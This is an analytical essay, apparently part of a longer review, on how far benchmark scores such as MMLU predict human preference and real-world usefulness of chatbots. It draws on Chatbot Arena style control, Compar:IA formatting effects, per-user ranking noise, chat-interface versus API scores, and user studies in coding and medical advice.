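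A correlation can't measure how much post-training matters, because it ignores any change that all the models share. If post-training added 200 points to every model's rating, base accuracy would predict the ratings just as well as if it added nothing. Every chat model in the sample had been through some kind of post-training. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 corresponds to about 300 rating points. The models that Ni and colleagues list span 360 points, from 927 for MPT-7B-Chat to 1287 for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the raters and prompts were different, but one round of post-training seems to have raised ratings by almost as much as the whole gap between a weak chat model and the best of its time. In the InstructGPT experiments, raters also preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

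The correlation of 0.95 may also be partly due to post-training rather than pretraining, because companies that can afford to train the strongest base models can usually afford more human feedback and better conversation data. Ni and colleagues note as an exception that post-training made more difference to some of the smaller models, all of which had been heavily post-trained.

Post-training doesn't affect every model equally, and the differences show up among models of similar ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku both scored 79.7% on MixEval and were only 0.2 points apart on MixEval-Hard, but Haiku's rating was 76 points higher, which implies it would win about 61% of their match-ups. The two models come from different companies, so post-training is only one possible reason. When ratings span 360 points, gaps like this leave the overall order mostly intact and the correlation high.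 But MixEval can't help someone choose between these two models because their scores are identical, which is the most extreme form of range restriction.

In experiments by Gudibande and colleagues, benchmark scores were a better guide to judges' ratings when the base model changed than when the training data did. Scores and ratings both rose with a larger base model. When the researchers kept the same base model and trained it on more conversations with ChatGPT, ratings soon levelled off and benchmark scores stagnated or fell.

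Accuracy can still predict preference among models built from the same base if some of the post-training has failed. This may be why it did so in Huang and colleagues' experiment with ten AI agents. Alpaca and the smaller Vicuna had both learned to hold a conversation, so there was no such failure to show up in their MMLU scores.

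## What voters respond to besides correctness

Post-training can make people like a model far more without raising its accuracy, so voters must respond to qualities that multiple-choice benchmarks don't measure. Length and layout are the easiest of these to measure. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, 1,396 people rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that, in these ratings, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, after adjusting for the model that wrote the answer and for other features such as relevance. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusal language with 2.1 fewer. Participants had said beforehand that factual accuracy was among the qualities they valued most, and they judged longer answers to be more factual,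 but the study did not check whether those answers were.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot Arena introduced style control in August 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's operators wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote from the difference between two strengths, a − b. Style control adds a term for each measured difference in style:

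P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄))

The four d terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how strongly votes follow that difference, and the program estimates it together with the models' strengths. For length, the difference is

d₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then rescales so that one unit is one standard deviation. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer. Before rescaling, answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, but answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02.

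The method works because the same models are compared many times, and A's answer is sometimes longer than B's and sometimes shorter. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, γ₁ is positive. The program then attributes some of a wordy model's wins to length and lowers its estimated strength.

In the 2024 votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. The length coefficient multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28, which is worth 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

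With all four features controlled, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis could not separate style from other qualities that accompany it. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so style control would attribute part of the benefit of being right to length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

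### Bold text and vocabulary in French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues' study of Compar:IA added measures of language to measures of length and formatting. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when each formatting feature increases by one standard deviation. The last column comes from the joint model, which includes every measured feature.

| Feature | Measured alone | With the other formatting features | Joint model |
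|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The estimates shrink because the features usually appear together. When lists are measured alone, the estimate for lists also reflects the bold text and extra length that tend to come with them. In the joint model, the association for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Greater length is associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning a vote.

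Varied vocabulary has the strongest positive association in the joint model, at 16.8%. A program measures it by moving a 50-word window through the answer and averaging the share of distinct words in each window. A window with 42 distinct words scores 0.84. This measure hardly depends on the answer's length, but it can rise when an answer contains many technical terms, so the result doesn't prove that voters enjoy rich prose.

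Each association is small for a single vote. An 11.0% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 52.6%, and a 16.8% increase raises it to 53.9%. These differences can still change the rankings, because they add up when a model differs from its opponents in several ways and because many models have nearly equal ratings. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

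Voters who exchanged several messages with the models seemed to care less about layout. In the joint model, the association for bold text was 15.8% after a single message and 3.1% in longer conversations, while the association for vocabulary hardly changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that layout matters most when a voter has little else to go on. A voter who has seen how two models handle a correction, for example, has better evidence. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different requests or habits from those who vote at once.

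### Style as bias or as part of quality

These associations could mean that bold text and length sway voters regardless of content, in which case style control removes a bias. They could also mean that models with more knowledge organise their answers better, in which case style control removes real information about quality.

Removing the effect of style should bring the ranking of models closer to rankings by capability if style is mere bias, and move it further from them if style is a sign of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this on seven capability benchmarks, six of which don't consist purely of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the change in each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the Compar:IA ranking, with 95% intervals.

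| Benchmark | After controlling for formatting | After controlling for all features |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.05) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.01) |
| GPQA Diamond | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.04) | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.01) |
| FrontierMath | −0.04 (−0.22 to 0.00) | −0.17 (−0.53 to 0.04) |
| LiveBench | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.10) | −0.06 (−0.41 to 0.27) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | −0.05 (−0.37 to 0.21) | −0.24 (−0.81 to 0.18) |
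| SciCode | −0.01 (−0.15 to 0.07) | −0.08 (−0.36 to 0.02) |
| Aider Polyglot | −0.04 (−0.31 to 0.20) | +0.16 (−0.19 to 0.55) |

Controlling for formatting moved the French voters' ranking slightly further from all seven benchmarks, though every interval includes zero. The seven declines are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on the same votes and many of the same models. The GPQA Diamond result is the most informative because its interval allows an improvement of only about 0.04. Formatting therefore doesn't explain much of the gap between that benchmark and French voters' preferences.

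Chatbot Arena's votes gave the opposite result. In the 2025 re-test, MixEval-Hard and IFEval both matched the style-controlled ranking better than the raw one. The two sites adjust for style differently. Both samples of models are also small, so chance could explain the conflict.

The link between length and votes gives some support to the idea that style is part of quality. Among Compar:IA's shorter answers, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among the longer ones. We would expect this if voters mainly object to answers that leave something out. A preference for length alone would not weaken so quickly, although it could also have a limit.

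Groups of voters can differ in whether they reward citations for being accurate or just for being there. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on models that search the web, and its voters favoured answers with more citations whether or not the sources supported the text. *SciArena* (2025), which used a voting site for questions about scientific literature, found that voters clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. Its voters also rewarded length less than Search Arena's did, with a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.33. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers marked down citations that didn't match the reference list.

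Voting sites could measure how much of the effect is bias by showing voters the same text with and without bold type, headers and lists. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that sites run this experiment and, in the meantime, publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

### Disagreement between voters

A preference rating also averages over people who may want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average Spearman correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with a Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most users.

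Noise could produce much of this disagreement. The users averaged 59 queries each. With one vote per query and two models per vote, each model appears about six times in a typical record. The standard error of a strength estimated from n votes against evenly matched opponents is about 2/√n, which for six votes is 0.82, or 142 rating points. Suppose that all 115 users had exactly the same taste, and that the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points. A user's estimated ratings would then correlate with the true ones at only about

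100 / √(100² + 142²) = 0.58

For a user with 25 votes, the figure would be 0.41. The observed Elo average of 0.43 is close to this range, so explaining it requires little real disagreement. With a wider spread of 150 points between models, the two figures would be 0.73 and 0.56, which would leave more room for differences in taste.

Taste can't explain the drop from 0.43 to 0.04, because both methods used the same users' votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. More likely, it is unreliable with so few votes. If a chat model has won every battle in a user's record, its best-fitting strength is infinite, and the order among several such models depends on the fitting program. This may not account for the whole drop, but the lower figure is poor evidence that people disagree.

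The paper's confidence intervals don't measure the noise in each user's ranking either. The interval for Elo, from 0.39 to 0.48, describes uncertainty about the average user. A better check would split each person's votes in half and see whether the two halves agree with each other more than with other people's votes, but Gârbacea and colleagues report no such check. They predicted users' ratings better from the topics and style of those users' queries than by assuming that everyone was average, but they tested this on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the prediction method.

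PRISM provides better evidence of lasting differences. People varied consistently in how much they rewarded length, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded it less in later ones. Yet *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that personal information barely helped predict which answer someone would rate higher. With about six conversations per person, adding it improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points.

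In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 of the participants returned after about 22 months and reread their own description of how an AI should behave. About 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. People readily agree with their own words, so this probably overstates how stable their choices are.

Groups of voters supply far more data than individuals. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. To limit noise in small groups, their statistical model gives each chat model an overall rating and adjusts it for each age, ethnic and political group. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18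 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

Some of these shifts are noise, since many of the lower-ranked models had ratings too close to separate. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, found its largest shifts in age groups with fewer than 200 evaluations and warned that they might be due to chance. Age differences of about three places out of 28 are compatible with a broadly shared ranking. But a benchmark gives everyone the same ranking, so it can't help a developer whose users are mostly over 55 if their tastes differ from younger people's.

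### Rising standards

Voters' standards change over time, unlike a benchmark's answer key. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes became more common for unchanged pairs of models, and the rise came partly from returning voters. Among voters who returned over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers' first votes on the same pair were also 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived.

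These higher standards hid most of the benefit of better models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average model in Chatbot Arena's battles improved by 245 rating points, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%. An unchanged model would have kept its MMLU score over the same period while users rejected its answers more often. Comparing accuracy with approval across several years will therefore underestimate how much people value the improvement.

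Preference ratings are safer because they depend on which answer wins, and the stronger model's share of clear wins held steady in 2024. But they can still change if the rating method counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues do. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and such votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about as much as they fell in the first seven months of 2024. Its score, counting half-wins, drops from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its rating lead shrinks from 83 points to 66. The models stay in the same order, but the same gap in accuracy would now go with a smaller gap in rating.

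Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models on the site as a reference. For 18 such models, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the trend measured on other models' pairs reduced the rise to 0.19 points. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether voters' standards have kept rising at the same rate since.

### Whether people notice errors

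Accuracy can affect preference directly only if people can tell when an answer is wrong, and the newest large experiment suggests that they often can't. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. For example, the correct medical answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg.

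On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random rating of a correct answer would be higher than a random rating of a wrong one only about 55% of the time. Labels and wording that expressed high rather than low confidence raised perceived accuracy by the same amount, from 3.62 to 3.77.

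People's trust in correct and wrong answers differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation before Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was right, and by almost two standard deviations afterwards. The gap was therefore small at first because people failed to recognise errors, not because they didn't care about them.

The experiment probably understates what voters on Chatbot Arena can detect. Participants judged a single answer to a question they hadn't asked, whereas voters choose their own questions and see two answers side by side. If one answer gives 100 mg and the other 500 mg, the voter at least knows to check. But *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* had people compare two models over at least three messages, and they called a tie in 65% of judgements on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% of judgements on the overall winner.

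In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This fits the earlier finding that crowd workers liked ChatGPT imitations that scored poorly on factual tests.

People judge answers better when they have the relevant information in front of them. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared pairs of answers and were given the background material needed to judge them. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they picked the answer that an automatic correctness score favoured 41 times (72%, interval 59% to 82%). Visitors to a voting site don't have such material unless they look it up or already know the subject.

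Many conversations also contain few facts to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found factual claims in only 12 of the responses, nine of which contained at least one error. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes, and another, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. Most of the other conversations were about recommendations, such as recipes and cities to visit, or about feelings, politics and morals.

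## Evidence from people using chatbots outside voting sites

Voting sites record which of two answers a person prefers. Other studies ask people how satisfied they are with a chatbot, or measure whether it helps them get something right. A benchmark that predicts one of these outcomes may not predict the others, because they can differ even for the same person. For example, someone may be satisfied with both ChatGPT and Claude, prefer ChatGPT's answers, and still make fewer mistakes with Claude.

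### The same questions in a chat window

Benchmark scores usually come from a model's API, which lets software send requests to the model. Most people use a website or an app instead, where the company adds hidden instructions and chooses the settings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions through both the APIs and the chat interfaces between March and May 2026. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They opened a new chat for each question, turned off memory, and asked each question five times.

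Six of the nine benchmarks were shortened versions of familiar tests, with 858 questions in all. The other three were BBQ (social stereotypes), AA-Omniscience (expert facts) and AITA, which tests whether a model sides with the person describing a quarrel. The last column of the table gives the Spearman correlation between the seven systems' rankings through the API and their rankings in the chat window.

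| Benchmark | API score | Chat window score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| MMLU | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| ARC | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| WinoGrande (fill in a blank) | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| AITA | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |
| HellaSwag | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
| AA-Omniscience | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |

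All seven systems scored lower in the chat window than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. On MMLU, GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from second place through the API to sixth in the chat window, while Gemini 3 Flash in fast mode rose from sixth to second. But API scores on MMLU ranged only from 93.0% to 96.4%, and the shortened test had 96 questions, so about three questions separated first place from last. On AA-Omniscience, where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, the order hardly changed.

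The average rank correlation across the nine benchmarks was 0.52, but this understates how stable the rankings are. If we average each system's published scores over all nine benchmarks before ranking the systems, the two rankings correlate at 0.93. A developer can therefore still use API scores to separate systems that differ clearly.

The cause of the gap is unclear. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to API requests for five systems, but the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Differences in sampling and reasoning settings didn't explain it either. Companies don't disclose which version of a model runs in their apps, so the apps and the API may have run different versions.

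No users took part, so the study can't show whether people notice the difference or mind it. The largest drop was on AITA, where Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.6% to 44.2%. This means that in the chat window it sided far more often with the person asking, which some users might prefer.

### Satisfaction with whole products

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025, recruiting them mostly through Reddit and professional networks. They received 388 responses and compared products using the 237 from the second wave. Respondents rated each chatbot they had used in the previous six months on a scale from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied).

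| Product | People rating it | Average satisfaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50 to 4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60 to 3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51 to 4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31 to 3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14 to 3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72 to 3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39 to 3.52 |

The top three are statistically indistinguishable, but they may still differ. If we treat the ratings as independent, the interval for the difference between Claude and ChatGPT runs from about −0.33 to 0.37. A true difference as large as the observed one between ChatGPT and Gemini could easily have gone undetected. A five-point scale also leaves little room to separate products that most people find fairly good.

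Awan and colleagues suggest that once models are capable enough, users care more about things like the interface, price and content rules than about small gains on benchmarks. That may be true, but they didn't compare their ratings with benchmark scores. The ratings are also for products rather than individual models, and "ChatGPT" covers several models on free and paid plans.

Self-selection is a more serious problem. People mostly keep using the chatbots that suit them, so several products could earn the same average rating from their own users even if one would clearly win a blind comparison. Respondents whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who came to it from another product rated it 2.82. That 1.34-point difference is larger than the gap between Claude and Llama. The sample was also unusual, since about 80% of respondents used chatbots daily and many were software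 developers.

Ratings differed more between products when respondents rated specific uses. For technical tasks, Claude averaged 4.00 and Gemini 3.19, a statistically significant difference. The survey also covers experiences that a blind vote leaves out, such as hitting usage limits or having a chatbot forget earlier instructions. ChatGPT users rated its interface design a more important reason for choosing it than answer quality (4.06 versus 3.55 out of 5). A benchmark of the underlying model can't predict satisfaction that comes from the interface.

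### User ratings of a coding agent

Random assignment avoids the problem of people choosing their own product. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and edits software. They randomly assigned one of two models to each new conversation. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work, the user could rate it from one to five stars. The whole study, which also tested other changes to the agent, covered about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. Users gave ratings in 1,747 of those sessions.

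Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4, even though GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks in the comparison. In the table, a positive number means the newer model did better.

| Type of task | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, ratings | Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5, ratings | Claude 4 to GPT-5, benchmark |
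|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | 24.2% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 21.8% |
| Fixing automated build and test failures | 20.0% | −4.4% | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| Fixing issues in existing code | 15.7% | 12.4% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described issues | 14.1% | 9.7% | −6.1% | 15.8% |
| Research | 11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | 14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | 4.1% | 2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | 0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | 19.0% |

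Most correlations between benchmarks and preference compare many models. This study compared two models at a time. For each pair, it correlated the seven differences in user ratings with the seven differences in benchmark scores, to test whether users favored a model most on the tasks where its benchmark lead was largest. The reported correlation was 0.66 for the two Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the paper gives −0.18 in its table and −0.11 in its text, and describes the relationship as negative. But the correlation calculated from the differences in the table is about 0.30.

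None of these figures is reliable, because each comes from only seven types of task. Without the build and test failures, the correlation for the second pair would be −0.35. The ratings for each task are also noisy, and the paper's prediction errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars. Even with 35 ratings for each model, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of about 0.3 stars, or 7% of the average rating.

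The lower overall rating for GPT-5 is better evidence, since users didn't choose their model and the difference was statistically significant. Users also sent 32% fewer messages with GPT-5 and pushed code to a shared repository 16% less often. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict the missing ones and corrected its errors with the real ratings. The difference in ratings between the two Claude models was significant only when these predictions were included, as the interval from human ratings alone runs from −4% to 12%.

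Star ratings measure preference more directly than task completion does. Their correlation with whether users pushed the agent's code was only 0.12, although pushing code is an imperfect sign of success. Ratings can also reflect delays, explanations and how well the agent understood the request. The study shows that success on realistic coding tests can fail to predict satisfaction, but it provides little evidence about multiple-choice tests because none of the seven benchmarks resembles MMLU.

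### MMLU questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) directly tested how well MMLU accuracy predicts task success. People used a chatbot to help them answer 396 MMLU questions covering conceptual physics, moral scenarios and three levels of mathematics. In the main study, 650 paid online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They had to send the chatbot at least one message but could write whatever they liked, and they earned 10 cents for each correct answer. Some tried each question alone before using the chatbot, while others could use it immediately.

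The researchers also tested both models alone. On a conventional few-shot test that allowed only a letter as the answer, the models' accuracy differed from that of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of model and subject. When the models received the question and options without instructions and could answer freely, the average difference fell to 10 points.

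The letter-only test does badly partly because it doesn't let a model work through a problem. On Stanford's HELM, GPT-4o's few-shot score was 84% for MMLU as a whole but 48% for high school mathematics. Someone who asks the chatbot for help normally gets a worked solution.

The model's free-text answers still predicted poorly which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy on its own and people's accuracy with its help was about 0.45. If chance errors were the only thing lowering the correlation, it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

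GPT-4o's advantage over Llama also shrank when people used the models. Tested without users, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate when both models could answer freely. Its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who tried the question first. The model with the higher benchmark score was also more useful to people, but by much less than the scores suggested. With only two models, the study can't show how well MMLU would rank a larger group.

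Only 34% of conversations matched the assumption behind a benchmark, that the user copies the question almost word for word, the model answers it, and the user submits that answer. In one question, users had to pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. Someone who asks the model only which numbers round to 500 will get a general explanation and must still apply it to the four options.

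Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which the person answered wrongly even though the model, working alone, had answered the same question correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of its conversations, gave no clear answer in 43%, and was wrong in the other 21%. For Llama, the figures were 23%, 34% and 43%. So in most of these failures, the model never gave the person a correct answer to accept or reject. In 69% of GPT-4o's cases and 58% of Llama's, the person's first real message was not a close copy of the question, and it often left out something the model needed. GPT-4o also labelled the conversations, so these percentages may contain some errors.

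People also sometimes did better than the model alone. Those using Llama were more accurate than the model on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on 15% and less accurate on 57%. When people had first tried a question without the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers with its help but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Because every question has a known answer, ChatBench can measure whether a conversation left someone better informed, which votes can't. But each worker used only one model, so the results don't show which model they would have preferred. The workers also answered questions that someone else had chosen.

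### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a much larger gap between a model's knowledge and its users' decisions. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as one based on a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Participants named the conditions that might be relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the correct answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses for each group.

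When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, they did so in about 69% of cases, a drop of roughly 26 points. Participants then listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a further drop of at least 34 points.

The transcripts help explain both losses. In a sample of 30 conversations, users began 16 with incomplete information and added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions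 barely better than chance.

People without an assigned chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Most of them used a search engine or a trusted website. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which participants got right 43% of the time overall. The models alone got it right in 56.3% of cases, so the drop from models to participants was much smaller than it was for naming conditions. Scoring may explain part of this difference, because a list of conditions counted as correct if any one of them matched, and models answering alone may have written longer lists than participants did.

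Bean and colleagues also gave the models a five-shot test of 236 multiple-choice questions about the same medical conditions, taken from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The models mostly passed the 60% mark required of doctors. On some topics they scored above 80%, but fewer than 20% of the people using them had answered the matching scenario correctly. Across topics, the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did.

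Small samples explain some of that. The tinnitus topic had only six questions, so a score of 80% on it has a standard error of 16 points. The study is better evidence that MedQA can't identify the scenarios in which people will struggle than that it can't rank models by usefulness, because it covered only three models. Even so, the order of the models changed. Of the three, Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when tested alone and most often in conversation, though the intervals for the conversations overlap.

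The study did not ask people to choose between models, and their preferences might not have exposed the failures. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this is only a hint that votes from the public could miss medical errors.

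### Newer models and trained users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models and members of the public. The closest test, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), used written messages instead of people. It partly repeated a different study, in which a health chatbot had underestimated the urgency of some cases. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose the right urgency in 63.6% of cases with exam-style prompts and 70.1% with messages written like a patient's.

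Those models did better in the more natural format, whereas Bean's participants did worse than the models did alone. The results are compatible because the natural-format messages were prepared in advance, so no patient could forget to mention a symptom, and no one had to act on the advice. Exam-style prompts can therefore underestimate how well a model would advise a patient, even when the model's score on its own overestimates how much the patient will benefit.

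Users' training matters as well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students may know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously. But expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews a trial in which 50 physicians had median diagnostic scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which could easily be chance. In another trial, with 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores for deciding on treatment by 6.5 points.

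*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends that developers publish results for people working with a model alongside the model's solo scores. It proposes giving real software problems to people alone, to the AI alone, and to the two together, working either at the same time or in turns. The same experiment could measure both task success and preference if participants used two models without knowing which was which and then said which they would choose again.
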